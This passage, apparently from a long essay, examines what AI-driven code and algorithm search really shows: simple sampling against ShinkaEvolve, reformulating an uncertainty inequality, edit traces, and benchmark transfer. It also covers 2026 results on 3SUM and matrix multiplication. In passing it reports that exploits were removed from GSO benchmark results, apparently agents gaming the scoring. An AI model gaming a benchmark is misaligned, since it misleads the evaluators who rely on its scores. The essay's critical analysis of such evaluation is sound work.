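| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
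| 16 points, squared distance ratio | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

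This is good evidence that a complicated framework is often unnecessary, but the wins are less impressive than they sound. Independent sampling has two outright wins, on sums and differences and on the kissing number, which is the most spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. Sequential sampling has four. On five of these six problems, including both that independent sampling won, none of the three methods reached even the earlier record. On the kissing number, independent sampling won by 438 spheres to 402, when people already knew how to place 592.

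Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. In a separate test with three runs and the same plain prompt, it reached its circle-packing value of 2.63598 only once, so a different single run could have done worse than sequential sampling. More runs could also have improved its results on other problems. Comparing the expected best of several runs would be fairer to both methods.

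This count can vary considerably between studies. An earlier workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems from the same source, compared with four in the later paper.

Results from other kinds of task are mixed. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised framework, on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. New programs for these competitions almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a simple piece of framework, a step in which the model repaired its code until it worked.

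Other groups have found that the choice of framework matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its framework outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with matched settings and budgets. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the software around an agent substantially affects what it discovers. These findings are compatible with Gideoni, Risi and Gal's, because one complicated framework can beat another while simple sampling does about as well as either.

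If simple sampling matches a framework's results, more of the gain can be credited to the model, because sampling relies on little else. It does still need the evaluator to pick out the best program and people to formulate the problem.

### A better formulation of the uncertainty inequality

The uncertainty inequality shows how much a formulation can matter. The problem concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For functions that are symmetric about zero, and for which neither $f(0)$ nor $\hat f(0)$ is positive, mathematicians have proved that

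$$A(f) \times A(\hat f) \ge C$$

for some positive constant $C$, and they want to know the largest $C$ for which this holds. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on $C$, so the task is to find one that makes the product small.

There are infinitely many functions to choose from, so a person has to pick a family for the program to search. AlphaEvolve used one from an earlier mathematical paper:

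$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2}.$$

The $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials, and the program chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$ so that $f(0)=0$. Every function in this family is its own Fourier transform, so the product is just $A(f)^2$. The mathematicians who introduced the family had obtained 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3521, which suggests that little further improvement is possible within this family.

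Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum to $n=7$, which gives eight coefficients instead of four, and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. The rescaling reduces the leading coefficient of $H_{28}$ from $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, to 1. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. The gain of 0.0039 is about 20 times AlphaEvolve's gain within the old family.

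The lower value is unsurprising because the new family contains the old one. All three methods tied within each family, so the gain came from the change of family rather than the choice of method. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from that of using eight coefficients instead of four. That would require testing rescaling with four coefficients and eight coefficients without rescaling.

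None of these values was a record. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (Lee, 2026) lists the square roots of the best bounds for the same problem, so its figures must be squared to compare them with these values.

| Source of the bound | Upper bound on $C$ |
|---|---|
| Family with four coefficients, original paper | 0.3523 |
| Same family, AlphaEvolve's first report | 0.3521 |
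| Family with eight coefficients | 0.3482 |
| Numerical construction by Cohn and Gonçalves | 0.3283 |
| AlphaEvolve's best result, according to Lee | 0.3216 |

Cohn and Gonçalves found their bound before AlphaEvolve found its own, and they also used a polynomial multiplied by $e^{-\pi x^2}$. AlphaEvolve's first target, 0.3523, was therefore already out of date, and the reformulation closed only about a sixth of the gap between 0.3521 and the human record. The improvement is still good evidence about the effect of a formulation, but it is not a new mathematical result.

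Gideoni and colleagues also made three other problems harder by restricting the allowed solutions. With each circle's radius capped at 0.1, all three methods packed 26 circles whose radii summed to 2.514. When the step functions for Erdős's overlap problem were limited to ten steps, all three methods reached 0.3824. With ten steps in the second autocorrelation problem, ShinkaEvolve got 0.868 and the sampling methods got 0.867.

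They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. The evidence supports this for small spaces, but the second autocorrelation problem suggests the opposite when the number of steps is unlimited. ShinkaEvolve then reached 0.8955, well above 0.8739 and 0.8795. A good framework may add little when the space is small enough for every method to find the best solution, and more when the space is large.

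### Hints and expert users

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing gives the best-known value, suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends SciPy's optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the plain prompt. The difference could still be due to chance. If the prompts were equally good, four successes in six runs would be split this way a fifth of the time.

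The same hints did not help the simpler methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the score for independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the score for sequential sampling fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their system tended to make. If so, giving every system the same expert prompt is not necessarily fair. Gideoni and colleagues used the plain prompt for their main comparison.

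A hint can be very short. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a finite grid of $q^2$ points. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to $q \log q$. They then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, and it eventually found several that did. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rises from 94,000 to a million.

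The hint contained no construction, so AlphaEvolve had to supply one. But sets of this size were already in the mathematical literature, and the formula may have helped the model recall how to build them.

Experts also help by designing the score. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs. A program therefore got credit for moving two cylinders closer together, and the search went faster and further. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem, but they give no controlled comparison.

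The time people put in varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A paper that reports only the model's computing costs omits this time.

### What the edits change

Comparing final scores shows whether a framework helps, but not what the model did inside it. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore recorded 121 runs of evolutionary code search in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs cover four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five models and 16 tasks, six mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

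A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several.

| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Adjusts part of an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a central part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a new part and keeps the old ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same output with less work |
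| Bug fix | Corrects an error |
| Pruning | Removes a part |
| Refactor | Reorganises the code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a library |

On a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels were exactly the same as a human's in 74.5% of cases.

Tuning was the most common type of edit. Edits that added or removed a library were the most likely to raise the score, with an odds ratio of 3.58. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, for example, that ratio would mean library edits raised it 47% of the time. Efficiency edits had a ratio of 1.61 and architectural changes 1.55. In one run, a single edit added two libraries for numerical optimization and replaced the whole program, and the score rose by 0.991.

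Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most score gains come from a small subset of edit types. Their odds ratios don't establish that, because they measure how often an edit helps, not how much. The three types with the highest ratios make up at most 16% of the edits. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits, so its share of the progress may be large.

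Much of the search repeated earlier work. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added had appeared in an ancestor of the program and then been removed, typically five iterations earlier. In one run, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back, and later repeated both changes.

The 30% probably overstates the waste. According to the paper's appendix, the figure also includes comments, blank space and lines that returned with different numbers. Restoring a line after a failed experiment can also be sensible. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is expected because deleted lines accumulate.

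The framework's settings also affected what the model wrote. On one contest problem, DeepSeek's reasoning model could edit parts of a program or rewrite it completely. When it made partial edits, 20% of the changed lines repeated a deleted line with new numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the program.

### Replaying and tuning

If the model's contribution is a particular insight, the same prompt might produce it again. Pelleriti and colleagues picked 36 programs from the runs, most of which had set a new best score, and sent the model each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but almost none were identical to the original. The median new program reached 76% of the original's score.

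They take this to mean that the gains are broadly reproducible even though the programs are not. But a replay can reach most of the score while reproducing little of the gain. Suppose a program scores 0.95, an edit raises this to 1.00, and a replay reaches 0.96. The replay has 96% of the score but only a fifth of the gain. Something like this happened in one of the paper's examples, where the replays had 96% of the score because they went back to the parent program. Testing whether the gains are reproducible would require comparing the replays' scores with the parents' scores.

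The second experiment kept a program's method fixed and tuned only its numbers. A language model picked out up to eight numbers, such as step sizes and cooling rates, and suggested a range for each. A standard technique called Bayesian optimization then tried 24 combinations, using the results so far to choose the next. The tuning gap is

$$\text{tuning gap} = \text{best score of the whole run} - \text{best score from tuning one program}.$$

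A large positive gap would mean that the search had found something that tuning could not.

Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs taken from the middle of a run, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 tuned programs with the best score of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, 100 iterations reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

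This is strong evidence that ordinary tuning could have done most of what the later part of these mathematical searches did, and more cheaply. It doesn't show that the whole gain came from tuning, because an intermediate program already contains any new methods the model found earlier in the run. Tuning the starting program in the same way would show how much the model had added by then.

### Gains that vanish on private tests

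Some of the recorded progress was only a better fit to the public test cases. For 30 combinations of framework and contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the first and last programs on the contest's private tests.

| Framework | Scored | Better on private tests | Worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

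Only 9 of the 30 improved on the private tests, and another 9 got worse despite a higher public score. Six of those nine losses were at most 200 rating points, including some of only one or three points, but the other three were large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program lost 1,610 points while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606. There were too few runs to tell whether the frameworks or chance caused that difference.

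### Help that is also a skill

Some of the six causes are things a good programmer does. An engineer who recognises that a standard solver can handle a packing problem has solved it well, and most employers would prefer that to a new algorithm. Choosing a better family of functions is mathematical work. If a model does these things without help, it seems wrong not to give it credit for them.

The person who wrote ShinkaEvolve's prompt recommended SciPy's routines in it, and so deserves the credit for that idea. A model deserves the credit when it adds a library unprompted, but the solver's developers still did the difficult part. Xpress and SCIP have found better packings than several of AlphaEvolve's without a language model. A gain from a library the model chose is therefore evidence of good judgement, not of a new algorithm.

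In the uncertainty experiment, people chose both families of functions and the models only filled in coefficients. People also chose the approach for the hexagon records, where Kravatskiy and colleagues decided that the model should write an improvement step for a standard search method. Nobody asked a model to make these choices, so the results don't show whether one could.

Newer models have done more than fill in a formulation. The uncertainty constant has a version for every number of dimensions, $d$. Mathematicians had conjectured that its square-root form, which Lee uses, approaches $\sqrt{d}/\pi$ as $d$ grows. Lee reports that an internal OpenAI model proved this conjecture, which no search over a fixed list of coefficients could do. Claude's 3SUM algorithm goes further in one respect, because nobody had set the problem and the model had been working on a different task.

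Recall of training data is harder to count as a skill in a test of discovery. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the Gemini 2.5 models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so the models could not have copied those results. They could have reproduced older solutions and standard methods, and disguising a problem, as OptiArena did with its games, may not prevent that.

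### Dividing the credit

Each possible cause needs its own control experiment, with several runs and everything else kept the same.

| Possible cause | Control experiment |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Run every method with both the old and the new formulation, then let the model write its own from a plain description |
| Hints | Remove the advice from the prompt |
| Search framework | Replace it with independent sampling from the same model at the same cost |
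| Numerical tuning | Tune the numbers in the starting program without letting the model edit it |
| Library solvers | Give the problem directly to the solver, then run the model without access to it |
| Memory | Use problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends, and switch off web access |
| The model itself | Put a weaker or stronger model into the same framework |

The last experiment has had different results on different problems. Georgiev and colleagues tried a cheap and an expensive model in AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but each token cost 15 to 30 times less, so it was the cheaper way to beat the published bound. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The gain from a larger model also depends on the framework, since AlphaEvolve benefits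 from larger models and FunSearch did not.

Because the causes of a gain interact, the credit can't always be divided among them. For example, after removing exploits from their GSO results, Deng and colleagues found that switching from OpenHands to PerfAgent raised Kimi-K2's successes from 4 to 6 and GPT-5.1's from 20 to 40.

Going from the weakest combination of model and framework to the strongest adds 36 successes. If the model changes first, the model accounts for 16 of them and the framework for 20. If the framework changes first, the model accounts for 34 and the framework for 2. The split depends on the order because PerfAgent helps GPT-5.1 far more than it helps Kimi-K2, and neither order is more correct. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the success counts for all four combinations.

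Dividing credit between people and models is even harder, since nobody can remove what a mathematician already knows and repeat the work. The best substitute is a detailed account of who did what. Lee names the three results that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove and describes each request. For one of them, Lee supplied the definitions and recurrence relations and asked the model to show that certain coefficients are never negative. For another, Lee had already proved every case but the last. These details show which steps the model helped with and how much of the problem Lee had already worked out.

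## What beating a target shows about general ability

Even when a gain is clearly due to a model, the model has improved only one program. The seventh premise is that this ability extends to other problems. The amount of evidence needed to support that premise depends on which of four claims someone wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This program is better | One correct program, a fair baseline and a difference larger than the noise |
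| This system can improve this task again | The success rate over independent runs with a stated budget |
| This system can improve tasks of this kind | Results on new tasks of a kind that someone defined beforehand, including the failures |
| This system can improve algorithms in general | The same for several very different kinds of task, without people adapting the system to each one |

FunSearch's cap set of 512 points proves that it can beat the target on that problem, but only 4 of its 140 runs succeeded. Huang's agent disproved the unit distance conjecture in all eight runs, which is good evidence that it can do so reliably but very little evidence that it can solve other problems.

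Repeating the same task can't replace testing on more tasks. Suppose a system always succeeds on half of all scheduling tasks and always fails on the other half. A researcher who runs one task 100 times will see either 100 successes or 100 failures, and will misjudge the system either way. One run on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks would give about 50 successes, close to the true rate. A small sample of tasks can still overstate a system's ability. A system that succeeds on 75% of tasks has a 6% chance of succeeding on all ten in a random sample of ten.

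The third claim also depends on what "tasks of this kind" means. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems, a useful figure because it counts the failures too. But people chose problems whose solutions could be scored, so the rate for open problems in general may be lower.

Finding a program that works on many inputs does not show that a system can solve many kinds of problems. FunSearch's bin-packing rule for short lists also worked on long ones, but FunSearch might still fail to find a good rule for another problem.

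### From fixing bugs to speeding up code

A model that fixes bugs well can still be poor at speeding up code, even though both tasks require finding the right place in a large library. Ma and colleagues give GPT-5 mini as an example. It solved 62.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. On SWE-fficiency, where the target is a developer's own speedup, its overall speedup ratio was only 0.019, according to the text of their paper.

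Their results table gives 0.039 for the same model in the same agent software. The table is sorted by score, and GPT-5 mini's position fits 0.039, so the 0.019 is probably left over from an earlier version.

Neither figure can be compared with 62.6%, because that is a share of tasks and the overall speedup ratio depends heavily on the few worst tasks. A breakdown of GPT-5 mini's patches allows a fairer comparison.

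| Result on SWE-fficiency | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 45% |
| Correct, but slower than the original code | 12% |
| Correct and faster than the original, but slower than the expert's version | 30% |
| Correct and faster than the expert's version | 13% |

GPT-5 mini produced correct and faster code on 43% of the tasks, about 20 points below its bug-fixing score. If success requires beating the expert, the drop is about 50 points. The choice of target therefore changes how well bug-fixing skill seems to transfer to speeding up code.

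There is still a real drop, and part of it may come from the tests. Unlike a bug fix, a speedup has to keep the code's behavior the same. In an average SWE-fficiency task, about 54,000 existing tests cover the part of the library that the expert changed, so a careless edit could fail many of them. Newer models may also show a drop of a different size, because GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025 and had only one attempt per task.

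GSO and SWE-fficiency, two optimization benchmarks, disagreed on 9 of the 28 pairs of models that Chen and colleagues compared. If both measure the same ability, they should agree more often than that. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 14 pairs on average, and on 9 or fewer about 14% of the time. There were 6 disagreements under GSO's scoring rule and 11 under SWE-fficiency's. Unrelated rankings would produce 6 or fewer 3% of the time, and 11 or fewer 27% of the time.

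The two benchmarks probably measure something in common, but eight models are too few to tell how much. The benchmarks are also similar, since both use developers' patches to well-known libraries. If even their rankings agree only loosely, a GSO score is a poor basis for predicting how well a model will pack circles or route vehicles.

A benchmark with several kinds of task can test this directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes one from September 2026 with 34 tasks in five areas, including performance engineering, scientific computing and AI research. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in the language Zig. Each model gets up to 20 hours per task and five attempts. The main score is the average over all five attempts, and the results also include the best and worst attempts and separate scores for some of the areas. The gap between the best and worst attempts is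 evidence about the second claim, and the separate scores are evidence about the third and fourth. The separate scores are rough, though, because there are only about seven tasks per area.

### Results that need no stopwatch

In autumn 2026, AI systems improved several algorithms that can be judged without timing them. Claude discovered one of these, an algorithm for 3SUM. Experts including Alman and Vassilevska Williams had failed to reach the same target using much the same idea. Those two had also tried to adapt matrix methods, but started from other identities.

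The number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and researchers have been trying to find $\omega$ since the 1960s. The school method gives an exponent of 3. Strassen's method splits each matrix into a 2×2 grid of blocks and uses 7 block products instead of 8. Repeating this inside each block gives $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. AlphaEvolve's method for 4×4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, which gives $\log_4 48$, or about 2.79. But by 2026 other methods had brought the exponent down to 2.371177.

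OpenAI proved in October that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is at least 9/4, so its value is exactly 9/4. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2. A benchmark designer who had asked them for a target might have chosen 2.1, which no algorithm can reach.

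The third result is for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Song (2026) with Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, gives a method that uses no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. No method can improve on that rate, because every method has to read the network. According to an earlier post on Aaronson's blog, the three researchers credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

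For open problems in the theory of algorithms, these results support the third claim better than any benchmark score does, because the problems are varied and well known, and experts had worked on them for decades. Counting every improved problem as a separate success would overstate the evidence, though. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list more than twenty other problems that now have faster algorithms, such as comparing RNA structures and finding the second shortest route through a network. All of these improvements follow from one new algorithm through reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. Earlier researchers had worked out most of those reductions, so the list is evidence of one success by Claude.

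The successes also came from different systems, so they show what AI as a field can now do, but not that any one model could have solved all three problems. Nobody can calculate a success rate without a list of the open problems that the same models failed to solve.

### Bounds that fell again within days

The website Big O Speedrun tracks these bounds and labels each new one as claimed, verified by people or verified in Lean. The table shows the best verified bounds as of 12 October 2026, six days after the date the site gives for the first breakthroughs. The last column compares the newest bound with the classic one for $n$ = 1 billion, ignoring constant factors.

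| Problem | Classic bound | First AI result | Best by 12 October | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | $n^2$ | $n^{1.9992}$ | $n^{1.962}$ | 2.2 times |
| Matrix multiplication | $n^{2.371177}$ | $n^{2.25}$ | $n^{2.25}$ | 12 times |
| Fourier transform | $n \log n$ | $n (\log n)^{1-10^{-13}}$ | $n (\log n)^{1-0.00102}$ | 1.003 times |
| Integer multiplication | $n \log n$ | $n (\log n)^{1-1.6 \times 10^{-55}}$ | $n (\log n)^{1-0.00152}$ | 1.005 times |

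For 3SUM, the first result lowered the exponent by 0.0008. Within a week, later entries lowered it by another 0.037, 46 times as much. The first step was still the hard one, because it showed that the exponent could be lowered at all. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also left room for improvement on purpose, publishing the simplest version even though they had found slightly better exponents with Claude.

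The size of an improvement is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. Small gains also do not show that little room for improvement is left. The Fourier transform entries of early October saved a fraction of one percent, but in November OpenAI proved that the true growth is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$, which for a billion values is 5.5 times less work than the classic bound.

The 3SUM entry of 1.962 came from a contributor called coldzy17. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI-generated and verified in Lean, with no human-written explanation. The entry shows that AI could improve the same bound a second time. This only partly supports the second claim, because anyone who tried in mid-October could start from a published breakthrough.

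Chan and colleagues also found a simpler algorithm of their own. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. The two numbers have no 1 in the same position, so their sum, 7, has a 1 exactly where either of them has one. For such pairs, finding two numbers with a given sum is the same as finding two sets with a given union, and a fast method for that already existed. Chan and colleagues modified it to compute only the unions they need. Most pairs of numbers have a 1 in the same position, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random in a way that preserves sums, and repeats this until a matching pair is likely to have no 1 in the same position.

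This gives an exponent of about 1.965, slightly worse than 1.962, so it would not be a record. But a ranking by exponent does not reflect the solution's other strengths. It takes about five pages and uses no matrix multiplication. The same approach also speeds up the search for five, seven or any larger odd number of values that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do.

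### What a timed test would record

In an hour, a computer that performs a billion steps per second can run an $n^2$-step algorithm on about 1.9 million numbers. At that size, the first new 3SUM bound saves only 1.2% of the steps, even if both methods have the same constant factor, and timing noise could hide that difference. The later exponent of 1.962 would halve the number of steps at about 83 million numbers.

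In practice the constants differ. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form. A benchmark that timed a faithful implementation would probably show a slowdown, which would count as a failure.

The same benchmark could give full marks to a change with no new idea in it.

| Change | Is the algorithm new? | Result of a timed test |
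|---|---|---|
| Claude's 3SUM algorithm | Yes, with a lower exponent than any before it | Probably a slowdown |
| The linear-time method for spanning trees | Yes, with the best possible growth | Probably no gain over existing programs |
| o4-mini's way of counting frames in Pillow | New to Pillow, with work that grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$ | Speedup of 4.2 |
| Switching on the vector option in GROMACS | No | Speedup of 2.23 |

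The entry for spanning trees reflects how good the old methods were. Bernard Chazelle's bound from 2000 is linear except for a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could exist.

Runtime benchmarks can miss real progress as well as overstate it. Both errors matter to someone who wants to know whether models can invent algorithms, but a user who wants a faster program need not care about the missed progress.

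Asymptotic bounds can mislead in the opposite direction, because a lower exponent may not come with a program. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October results, points out that the original proof of the 9/4 bound is non-constructive, meaning it shows that sufficiently fast methods exist without building one. The first of the four claims, that this program is better, therefore could not apply to matrix multiplication, because there was no program.

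*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit method at the end of October. It starts from a way to reduce the work of multiplying polynomials, which are expressions such as $3 + 2z + z^2$. Suppose one polynomial $A$ must be multiplied by each of $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_{c+1}$.

1. Multiply $A$ by the $c$ differences $P_j - zP_{j+1}$ instead.
2. Add up the results, shifting each one along by one more power of $z$. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves $A P_1$ at one end and $A P_{c+1}$ at the other. The remaining products follow from the differences.
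3. Use the empty space between the two ends to carry part of one more product.

This takes $c$ multiplications and gives $c+1$ complete products and part of another. The gain is small, but Pass uses this method in many variables at once, so the gains multiply. Pass then turns the result into a method like Strassen's with far larger blocks. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are so large that it would be worth using only on absurdly large matrices.

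### What a score leaves out

Speed and exponents also don't show whether anyone would want the code. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and they did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the models' results to account for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

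Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were correct but badly written. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models, so a stricter definition of success can also change how models compare.

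METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The patches also fixed bugs rather than making code faster. Reviewers could be stricter with a speedup, because the old code already works and they can keep it.

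A rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has passed such reviewers. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is equivalent to one machine in every 143, but a speedup of 1.007 on a benchmark such as Accelerate Bench would be too small to distinguish from noise.

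This case gives a kind of evidence that a benchmark can't provide, because the rule works on whatever jobs arrive, not on a fixed set of inputs, and Google's engineers chose to keep it. Google DeepMind says the engineers kept it partly because it is short, readable code whose behaviour they can predict and debug. But the company is reporting on its own product, and its announcement gives no details of the rule that this one replaced. The old rule could have been a weak baseline, like the starting programs that users often give AlphaEvolve.

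Google DeepMind's report of May 2026 adds cases from other fields. AlphaEvolve changed how the Spanner database reorganises its stored data, which cut the extra writing this causes by 20%. It also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months. It improved FM Logistic's routes by 10.4%, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the routes total only about 144,000 kilometres a year, roughly what one or two long-distance trucks drive. The percentage is 15 times the one for Google's data centres, but the operation is far smaller.

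Databases, caches and delivery routes have little in common, so these cases come closer to supporting the fourth claim than a score on any single benchmark would. But they are selected successes, and the company does not report how often such efforts failed. Experts also chose each problem and decided how to score it. The cases therefore support a narrower claim, that AlphaEvolve can improve algorithms in many fields when people who know the field set up the task.
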